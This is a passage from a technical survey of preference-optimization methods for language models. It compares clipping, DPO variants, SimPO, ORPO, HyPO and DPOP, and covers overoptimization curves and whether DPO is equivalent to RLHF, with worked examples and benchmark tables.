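Language models start from a much better policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2024) used PPO to train two 2023 models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, on summarization and dialogue. For every combination of model and dataset, clipping changed the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average. Turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to learning, and removing the probability ratio as well slightly improved the reward. They suggest that destructively large updates are rare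 because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

The simplified method also won more comparisons than PPO, for example 52.3% against 32.0% for Llama-7B on dialogue. But it also estimated advantages differently, so this gap does not measure the effect of the clip alone. It also kept the KL penalty, so the result does not show that training works without any limit on how far the policy drifts.

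More recent work shows that the answer depends on how often training reuses each batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that when the old and new policies are the same, all ratios equal 1, so a clip has no effect even when switched on. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested heavy reuse by training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with up to 16 passes over each batch of generated answers. The baseline was GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, even with its clip on.

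As an alternative, Çağatan and colleagues replace the clip with a quadratic penalty. With the same limits as before, the objective for each token is

$$\rho A-2.5\,|A|\,(\rho-1)^2$$

For an advantage of 1, the penalized objective peaks at a ratio of 1.2 and then declines, so it pulls a ratio of 1.25 back toward 1.2. It differs from ratio clipping as IPO, which pulls back, differs from the hinge loss, which goes flat. The penalty kept training stable for more passes and matched GRPO's accuracy.

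In ordinary RLHF, Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 59.6 to 47.0 after training with a clipped objective, but only to 55.6 with the penalty. On AlpacaEval, a comparison of chatbot answers, the penalty lowered the raw win rate from 18.2% to 17.1% but raised the length-corrected rate from 7.3% to 11.3%. But the penalty also slows updates inside the permitted range, so smaller steps may explain part of the improvement.

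### Gating the push on the dispreferred response

A norm clip treats a whole batch alike. Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a dispreferred response when it is already very unlikely, which is where squeezing does most harm. They compute the geometric mean $s$ of its token probabilities and turn it into a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_w-g\,r_l\,]\big)$$

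Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-probability changes from the reference model on the preferred and dispreferred responses. The gate is 0.92 at a mean token probability of 0.15, 0.5 at 0.10, and 0.08 at 0.05, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version uses the response's least likely tokens instead, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

Because the gate never closes completely, the loss still approaches zero as the dispreferred response's probability does, so an infinite margin is still optimal. But gating does more than slow training, because it makes the loss depend on shifts common to both log-probabilities. Lowering both by 1 reduces the gated margin by $1-g$. With a gate of 0.5 and beta at 1, the loss would be 0.07 for policy A and 0.88 for policy B from the earlier example, whereas plain DPO gives both a loss of 0.095.

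Mouiche and Bahi tested the method on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows average changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, mean probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

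IPO and the first gated version reached the same margin, so a smaller margin cannot explain why gating preserved more probability on unrelated responses. With gating, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

The evidence that gating improves output is weaker. Judge models favored the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. All four models are several generations old, and Mouiche and Bahi leave safety tests and standard chat benchmarks to future work.

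### Quality can peak before the first epoch ends

Many DPO runs stop after one epoch, a single pass over the data. Quality can start to fall before then, when no pair has been repeated, so stopping after one epoch doesn't always prevent the decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same problem in RLHF. They let one "gold" reward model stand in for humans, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimized policies against the second. Pushing its score too high could lower the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

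$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The curve starts at zero, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found curves of the same shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at seven values of beta. Win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. In runs with a small beta, the best checkpoint often came after only 25% of the epoch.

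IPO drifted less at the same beta and was less prone to decline. Larger models were also less prone to decline, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting for summary length did not remove the peak in the model tested.

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ordered correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer could not have used them to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the policy gets worse because the loss does not constrain responses outside the data. In a toy problem with one preference pair and a small recurrent network, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

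The later Command R experiments showed a similar decline at very wide margins, and Kruzhilov's loss curves were equally poor indicators of drift. The Pythia results suggest that the peak depends on model size as well as beta, and none of this evidence shows that current large models peak at the same point.

### Whether the trained policy still matches the derivation

If developers stop training to avoid the loss's minimum, it is unclear how DPO's derivation applies to the model they keep. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) address this question in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*.

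1. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the formula for the optimal policy holds, and that formula assumes training can choose any policy at all.
2. Real training cannot. Early stopping, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and the network's size all restrict the choice. One epoch at a fixed learning rate, for example, allows only policies within reach of a limited number of updates.
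3. Within a restricted set of policies, the one that minimizes the DPO loss can differ from the one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty.
4. The trained policy is therefore not, in general, the one that the derivation describes, and DPO's practical success is not evidence for the derivation.

Removing the training constraints would not restore the equivalence in practice, because with one label per pair the DPO loss has minimizers that do not depend on the reference model. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of beta observed in practice to those constraints.

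The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a theorem, and the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues is an instance of it. But the theorem shows only that the two policies can differ, not that they differ much.

Hu and colleagues' experiment is of limited use for estimating the size of the difference. They trained a three-response policy with each objective and added the same squared penalty to both, to imitate weight decay. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it increased. But the objectives are on different scales, so the same penalty does not constrain both policies equally, which could account for some of the gap.

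The workshop paper *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* states that the derivation "no longer holds" under constraints. Its published successor, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that the equivalence "may be obfuscated." Both versions also derive the DPO loss from a Gaussian-noise estimation problem unrelated to RLHF. Hu and colleagues include the same derivation to show that one loss can have several derivations, not because they believe preference data are Gaussian. Asadi and colleagues also showed this with their altered KL penalty. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge the loss by how it behaves in training.

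*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues, without relying on limits to training, that the equivalence holds only if the RLHF-optimal policy favors the responses that humans prefer, which it may not. Suppose that beta is 1, the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the dispreferred one's, and the reference model makes the dispreferred response 100 times as likely as the preferred one. The optimal policy still makes the dispreferred response about 37 times as likely, even though its DPO loss is lower than the reference model's.

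### Early stopping as ordinary regularization

The natural reply to Hu and colleagues is that early stopping is a standard way to prevent overfitting, and nobody expects a regularized model to minimize its training loss. The theory of logistic regression supports this reply. DPO is logistic regression if the margin is linear in the weights, which is roughly true for small changes to a network.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have more parameters than training examples and are trained on noisy labels. Such a model can fit every label, including the wrong ones. If training continues indefinitely, its weights grow without limit and its expected loss on new data becomes infinite. Stopping at the right time instead makes its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount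 of training data grows.

Stopping DPO training at the right point would be a real fix, because the policy would then have roughly the finite margin that an unlimited number of annotators would have set.

Early stopping also resembles an explicit penalty on the distance from the starting weights, which does give the loss a finite minimum. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods' solutions can be matched so that their directions differ by at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. This match is loose, and the proof doesn't cover language models, whose loss is not convex in their weights.

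The main gap is that the stopping time in Wu and colleagues' theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. Developers usually use a held-out measurement instead, but in the Pythia experiments the preference loss did not track quality. The measurement would have to score text that the model generates. Even correct probabilities on the pairs would not be enough, because policies A and B have the same margin and therefore the same predicted preference.

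The reply is enough when a developer claims only that a particular checkpoint performs well, and has tested the text it generates on prompts like those it will receive. It does not justify claiming that the checkpoint maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength beta. The stopping time, learning rate and optimizer also determine how far the policy moved, so another developer who copies only the loss and beta may get a different policy.

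## Changing or removing the reference model

In DPO's derivation, the reference model is the anchor of a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. It does much less in the loss itself, as regrouping the terms of the margin shows:

$$m=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad \Delta_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

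In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) write DPO as a classifier with score $\Delta_\theta$ and a fixed offset $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A frozen reference model contributes one number per pair, which a developer could compute once and store.

For policies A and B from the earlier example, the offset is ln 2, because the reference model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. A reference model that gave them 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.000002 and 0.000001, would have the same offset and so the same loss for every policy. The offset does not depend on how likely the responses were at the start, so it cannot restrain a common shift, and A and B have equal losses under any reference model.

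The offset sets where each pair starts on the loss curve. At the first step, $\Delta_\theta$ equals $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. Without the offset, pairs that the model already orders correctly would start with less weight and the others with more. If the loss has a finite target margin, the offset also determines the final ratio between the two probabilities. In plain DPO with one label per pair, the target is infinite, and the offset affects only how the model approaches it.

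### Letting the reference model follow the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model during training. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), has a soft version that blends the policy's weights into the reference model after every step, and a hard version that copies the policy over the reference model every $\tau$ steps:

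$$\text{soft: }\;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\qquad\qquad \text{hard: }\;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta$$

They reason that the DPO loss flattens as the margin grows. If the preferred response has begun to lose probability by then, the gradient may be too small to reverse the fall. A hard update resets the margin to zero and restores every pair's initial weight. But the loss still depends only on the margin, so it doesn't specifically favor raising the probability of the preferred response.

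The updates also change the objective. Suppose each round between hard updates reached the exact optimum for the same reward. The optimal-policy formula would then apply once per round, and after $K$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds with beta at 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round with beta at 0.01. A finite target margin also applies only to each round. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target is a margin of 5 nats relative to the latest reference model, so after ten rounds the margin relative to the original model could be 50 nats. PPO's clip is likewise relative to a recent policy, so it doesn't limit the total change over many updates.

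Updating the reference model also removes the slowdown that usually keeps plain DPO away from its degenerate optima. In the simplified case of one pair and plain gradient descent, with $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching a margin of 100 nats takes about 800 times less training with a hard update every 10 nats than with no updates. Soft updates can remove even more of the slowdown. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, an update at every step and a steadily moving policy, the reference model trails by less than two steps, so the measured margin stays near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about $\beta/2$. This is close to the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Only the learning rate and the length of the run then limit the drift. Hugging Face's default, a 60% blend every 512 steps, removes much less of the slowdown.

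TR-DPO performed better in experiments than this analysis might suggest. On the earlier toy problem, in which DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, both versions of TR-DPO lowered the probability of those sequences and raised the probability of the preferred one. Gorbatovski and colleagues then trained Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization, with beta at 0.05, $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\tau$ at 512. With GPT-4 judging 500 samples, TR-DPO beat DPO in 8 of 12 combinations of model size, task and update rule. These included all four combinations at 2.8 billion parameters, the size they had used to explore the settings.

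The DPO baseline for Llama-3-8B came from another paper. After SFT on open data, the hard version had a length-controlled win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.2% for that baseline. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained both methods themselves for *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* and found a smaller gap, 31.8% against 24.3%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO reached a higher peak quality, but at a larger KL divergence from the original SFT model. At small divergences the methods performed about equally. Lowering beta in ordinary DPO did not match the improvement. This result is compatible with the formula for $\pi_K$, because the formula describes exact optima that training doesn't reach. Lee and colleagues object that updates on a fixed schedule may increase divergence more than the improvement requires. TR-DPO's loss no longer measures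 distance from the original model, which is the distance that matters to a developer who relies on the reference model to preserve earlier safety training.

### SimPO: average log-probabilities and a fixed margin

Removing the reference model exposes the bias against longer responses in summed log-probabilities. In DPO the reference model has nearly the same bias, so subtracting its log-probabilities cancels most of it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and instead divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

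$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO calls $\gamma$ the target reward margin, but the loss keeps falling after a pair reaches that margin, so an infinite gap between the chosen and rejected responses is still optimal. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to half its maximum when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher than the rejected one's. A larger $\gamma$ only keeps the weight high until the gap is wider.

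SimPO also doesn't penalize a common shift in the two log-probabilities when the responses have equal length, so policies A and B get the same loss. When the lengths differ, a common shift can lower the loss. If a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token dispreferred one each lose 60 nats of log-probability, their per-token averages fall by 0.3 and 0.6 nats, which widens the gap between them by 0.3.

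Meng and colleagues argue that averaging matches how models generate text, since beam search ranks candidates by average log-probability. The dispreferred response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the chance of generating a response depends on its total probability.

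They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from either their own SFT models or released chat models. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, including Mistral runs with parts of SimPO removed.

| Method | Mistral, own SFT | Mistral, chat | Llama, own SFT | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
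| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO with γ at 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

Length normalization matters most. Without it, the model wrote long, repetitive answers and scored below DPO. As $\gamma$ grew, the model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, so a developer who tuned $\gamma$ by ranking accuracy would have chosen too high a value. The preferred responses also became less likely with larger $\gamma$.

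SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. The small divergence is therefore mostly due to the training procedure. They acknowledge that without a reference model, a policy could in principle degenerate even while reaching a low loss.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give conflicting rankings. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) found SimPO ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, 26.7% to 21.7%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) used different training data and found SimPO slightly behind, 15.3% to 16.4%. That paper's own method kept the reference model, averaged its log-ratios over tokens and scored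 21.6%. It also changed how the loss handles the strength of a preference and the uncertainty of a prompt, so the gain can't be attributed to averaging alone.

### How averaging changes beta

SimPO works best with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, which looks like a much stronger setting than DPO's usual 0.1. The two numbers multiply different quantities. If both responses have $n$ tokens, multiplying the average by $\beta$ is the same as multiplying the sum by

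$$\beta_{\mathrm{sum}}=\frac{\beta}{n}$$

A beta of 2 is therefore equivalent to 0.04 for responses of 50 tokens, 0.01 for 200 tokens and 0.002 for 1,000 tokens. The 200-token value is a tenth of DPO's 0.1. When the two responses differ in length, no single value is equivalent, because each log-probability is multiplied by a different factor.

Averaging also lets the margin scale with length. In DPO with a beta of 0.1, a scaled margin of 2 corresponds to 20 nats at any response length. With averaging and a beta of 2, the same scaled margin corresponds to one nat per token, or 200 nats between two 200-token responses. Each token in a long response gets a smaller gradient, but the total margin can grow larger before the loss flattens.

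In Im and colleagues' tuning, the best beta rose from 0.03 with DPO to 1 with averaging for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 0.03 to 3 for OLMo-7B, and from 0.01 to 3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each DPO value was the lowest they tried for that model, and the two values of 3 were the highest, so the true optima may be even further apart.

### ORPO: odds in place of a reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine SFT and preference training in one stage. They start from the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, $p$, and compare the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses:

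$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term is an SFT loss on the preferred response. The second adds a mild penalty on the dispreferred one, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main runs.

Hong and colleagues prefer the odds ratio to the probability ratio because it reaches the same log-ratio with less suppression of the dispreferred response. With $p_w$ at 0.5, for example, a log-ratio of 3 requires lowering $p_l$ to 0.025 with probabilities but only to 0.047 with odds. The difference vanishes when $p_w$ and $p_l$ are both small, because $1-p$ is then close to 1.

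Unlike a pure difference in log-probabilities, the odds term changes when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount, but only weakly. If the responses in policies A and B are single tokens, the odds loss before weighting is 0.03 for A and 0.05 for B. The SFT term is 0.92 for A and 6.91 for B, so it provides nearly all of ORPO's protection against policy B. This loss is not derived from a KL-penalized objective, and the policy is restrained by imitating the preferred responses.

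After training on UltraFeedback, Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 6.4% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when trained with ORPO and 0.8% when trained with SFT followed by DPO. Mistral-7B won 11.3% with ORPO, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a published Mistral model trained with DPO. Hong and colleagues could not compare the two methods on Llama-2, because SFT followed by three epochs of DPO produced outputs they could not evaluate. In smaller tests with OPT models on Anthropic's dialogue data, a reward model scored ORPO's outputs above DPO's in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion.

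### N-DPO: penalizing a change in the pair's total

Im and colleagues keep the reference model and give it a second role. Their N-DPO averages the log-ratios over tokens and adds a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability. With $p$ again as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)+p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)+p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

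Unlike the offset $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, this term depends on how likely the responses were at the start. For single-token responses and $\lambda = 0.1$, it adds 0.70 to the loss of policy A and 1.12 to that of B. It penalizes A because A raises the pair's total probability from 0.03 to 0.42. A policy with the same margin that gives the preferred response 0.0286 and the other 0.0014 has zero penalty, because the total stays at 0.03. N-DPO rules out the collapse of both probabilities but also discourages a large rise in the preferred one.

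An infinite margin is still optimal. The dispreferred response's probability can fall to zero without penalty if the preferred response's probability rises by the same amount.

The penalty is weaker for long responses than the phrase "total probability" suggests. If the log-probabilities of two 100-token responses both fall by 10 nats, each exact response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but each per-token average falls by only 0.1, which adds 0.001 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A fall of 100 nats would add 0.1.

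The average can also hide large changes to individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats. N-DPO reduced these extreme drops in Llama and OLMo but made them worse in Mistral, where the largest went from −23 to −40 nats.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | General benchmarks, DPO | General benchmarks, N-DPO |
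|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The last two columns show the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. N-DPO did better throughout, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to length-normalized DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This is no larger than the unexplained difference of 1.9 to 4.4 points between N-DPO's own scores in the two sets of results. The learning rates selected for N-DPO were also about three times higher than those for DPO.

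### A separate beta for each pair

Lee and colleagues keep the reference model fixed and vary beta. Their method, ε-DPO, makes a small change to beta for each pair at each training step:

1. It estimates what the policy would be under a slightly lower beta by moving its logits a little further from the reference model's. For a slightly higher beta, it moves them a little closer.
2. It computes $\Delta_\theta$, the log-ratio between the two responses, under the lower, current and higher beta.
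3. If the log-ratio falls steadily as beta rises, the pair gets the lower beta, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it rises steadily, the pair gets the higher one, $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise beta stays the same.
4. The average of the batch's betas becomes the starting value for the next step.

The estimates reuse logits that DPO already computes, so they need no extra passes through either model. Lee and colleagues report better chatbot scores than DPO and TR-DPO, and a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than TR-DPO.

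With a single label, every pair still has an infinite target margin. The objective's penalty strength is also no longer fixed, and the rule doesn't limit how far beta can move over a run. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, for example, 400 consecutive steps in which every pair favored the lower value would divide beta by more than 50. The initial beta reported in a write-up would then describe the run poorly.

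### When the reference model favors the wrong response

Because DPO measures improvement over the reference model, a policy can have a low loss on a pair and still rank the dispreferred response higher. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.10. A policy that gives them 0.03 and 0.04 has a margin of ln 3 + ln 2.5, or about 2.0, even though the dispreferred response is still more likely. With beta at 1, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

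Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, HyPO, changes one line of the loss so that a reference model that favors the wrong response counts as neutral:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\,]\big)$$

In the example, HyPO replaces the offset of −2.3 with zero, and the weight becomes 0.57. But the difference between the two methods depends heavily on beta. At a beta of 0.1, ignoring the factor of beta in front, the weight is 0.45 under DPO and 0.51 under HyPO, so DPO barely reduces it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with beta at 1 but chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO-style losses in their experiments. At those values, premature satisfaction matters mainly when the reference model favors the wrong response by tens of nats.

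Length alone can produce gaps of that size. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs had a negative $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ even with a reference model trained by SimPO. They summed log-probabilities, so this share probably includes many pairs in which the preferred response was simply longer. On such pairs, HyPO trains the model to give the longer response a higher total probability than the shorter one. The same pressure led to long, repetitive text in SimPO without length normalization. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points above DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 3.8 points higher, which suggests that longer answers account for part of the raw gain.

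When HyPO and DPO were trained from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model with the same settings, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs ordered correctly by absolute probability from 55.9% to 60.4%. It won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO. The main benchmark results also use a SimPO-trained reference model and an added margin of 10. For Llama-3-8B, the complete recipe averaged 8.9 points more than DPO, and the one-line change alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

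HyPO leaves the target margin infinite and the common shift unconstrained. It also breaks the link to the original objective, because the clipped offset depends on which response the annotator chose, and no single reference model could produce such an offset. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes harder toward the error than DPO would.

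The same case underlies the argument in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy favors the preferred responses. That requires, for every pair,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The paper argues that when this condition fails, training can stay for a long time among policies that improve on the reference model but still order the pair incorrectly, like the policy with 0.03 and 0.04.

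The condition correctly describes when the optimal policy ranks a pair of responses as humans do, but when it fails, it fails for both DPO and RLHF. The DPO derivation uses only the reward difference, which the margin gives correctly whichever response the policy favors. If 88% of annotators choose the first response and beta is 1, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss is about 2.0, and the RLHF-optimal policy has the same margin. Both methods favor the wrong response because the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and the paper notes this for RLHF's optimum. With beta at 0.1, the shared optimum has a margin of about 20 and favors the right response.

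DPO and RLHF do differ when the label is unanimous. DPO's target becomes infinite, so minimizing its loss eventually makes the policy favor the preferred response, while RLHF with a finite reward may still fail to do so. The paper proposes adding a constraint to the RLHF objective that requires the policy to favor the preferred response. This constraint replaces the original trade-off with a different goal, which may well be what the designer wants.

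### Prompts the reference model already handles well

The opposite problem arises when the reference model is already right. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that matches an ideal policy on some prompts and is far from it on others. They study a class of losses, including DPO and IPO, that apply the same fixed function of the two probability ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to every pair. They prove that, under mild conditions, if minimizing such a loss moves the policy closer to the ideal on the prompts where the reference model is far from it, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on the prompts where the reference model matches it.

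The reason is that the margin is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, whether the reference model is good or bad. For almost any preference data, the loss can then fall further if the margin moves away from zero. Suppose that each prompt has only two responses, 80% of annotators prefer the first, and the ideal policy gives the first a probability of 80%. With unlimited labels, DPO's minimum gives it these probabilities:

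| Beta | Reference model starts at 80% | Reference model starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 22% |
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 80% |

No single beta both repairs the bad prompt and preserves the good one. A beta of 0.5 repairs the bad prompt exactly but drives the good one to 98%, while a beta of 10 nearly preserves the good prompt but hardly improves the bad one.

Whether the move from 80% to 98% is harmful depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues assume that an ideal policy reflects the spread of human preferences. A designer who always wants the most popular answer would welcome the change, which the RLHF objective also rewards. But when a prompt has several good answers, or people reasonably disagree about it, the change removes variety that the reference model had preserved.

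HyPO falls outside this class of losses because its offset depends on the sign of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It still does not protect the good prompts, since it reduces to DPO on every pair the reference model orders correctly.

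## Terms that hold up the preferred response's probability

A finite target margin, smaller updates or a different reference model can all still allow a policy to lower both responses' probabilities. A more direct fix is a loss that increases when the preferred response becomes less likely. In some of these losses, lowering the dispreferred response's probability further can offset that increase, but in others it can't, however far that probability falls.

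### DPO-Positive puts a price on lost probability

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in 2024. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits them with showing that DPO can make the preferred response less likely, especially when the two responses are similar. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in one digit and then continue with the same words, which can lead to gradient entanglement.

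DPOP subtracts a penalty from the scaled margin when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. With $r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each response, *Rethinking DPO* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used whole-number penalty weights from 5 to 500.

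Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, a wider margin can offset it. With beta at 1 and $\lambda$ at 5, policy A from the earlier example keeps its loss of 0.095 because it has made the preferred response more likely. Policy B has made that response 20 times less likely, so its loss rises to about 12.7. But B's loss returns to 0.095 if it cuts the dispreferred response's probability by a further factor of $20^5$, or 3.2 million.

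That factor is only 15 nats, which a 100-token response loses if each token's probability falls by 14%. With a penalty weight of 500, the same offset would take about 1,500 nats, or 15 per token, which training is unlikely to reach. In general, offsetting each nat that the preferred response loses below its reference value takes $1+\lambda$ nats of extra suppression of the dispreferred response. The degenerate optima remain at any weight, because a policy that gives the dispreferred response zero probability and the preferred one any positive probability still minimizes the loss.

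The penalty does change how the probabilities move during training. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, a DPO step lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 0.6 units. If that log-probability is already below its reference value, DPOP with $\lambda = 5$ multiplies the upward push on it by 6, and the same step raises it by 4.4 units. Above the reference value, the loss is plain DPO and the log-probability falls. Training therefore tends to hold the preferred response near its reference probability while the dispreferred response's probability keeps falling.

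*Rethinking DPO* reports results for DPOP on a toy problem with four prompts and four responses to each. DPOP stopped the preferred responses from losing probability, but on one prompt the preferred response ended with almost exactly the probability it started with. Some responses outside the data still gained probability, as they did under DPO.

(*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the name DPOP for a different method, which penalizes a response that the model itself has generated.)

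### A floor that suppression cannot offset

*Rethinking DPO* proposes a loss called Bounded DPO that does set a floor. It replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the margin with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, this mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so lowering the dispreferred response's probability toward zero soon has little effect on the loss. Policy B's loss is 2.40, and reducing that probability to zero would lower it by only 0.005. If every step lowers the loss on a pair, the preferred response can never fall below half its reference probability. But ordinary training lowers the average loss over many pairs, so the loss on a single pair can rise, and the guarantee may not hold for that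 pair.

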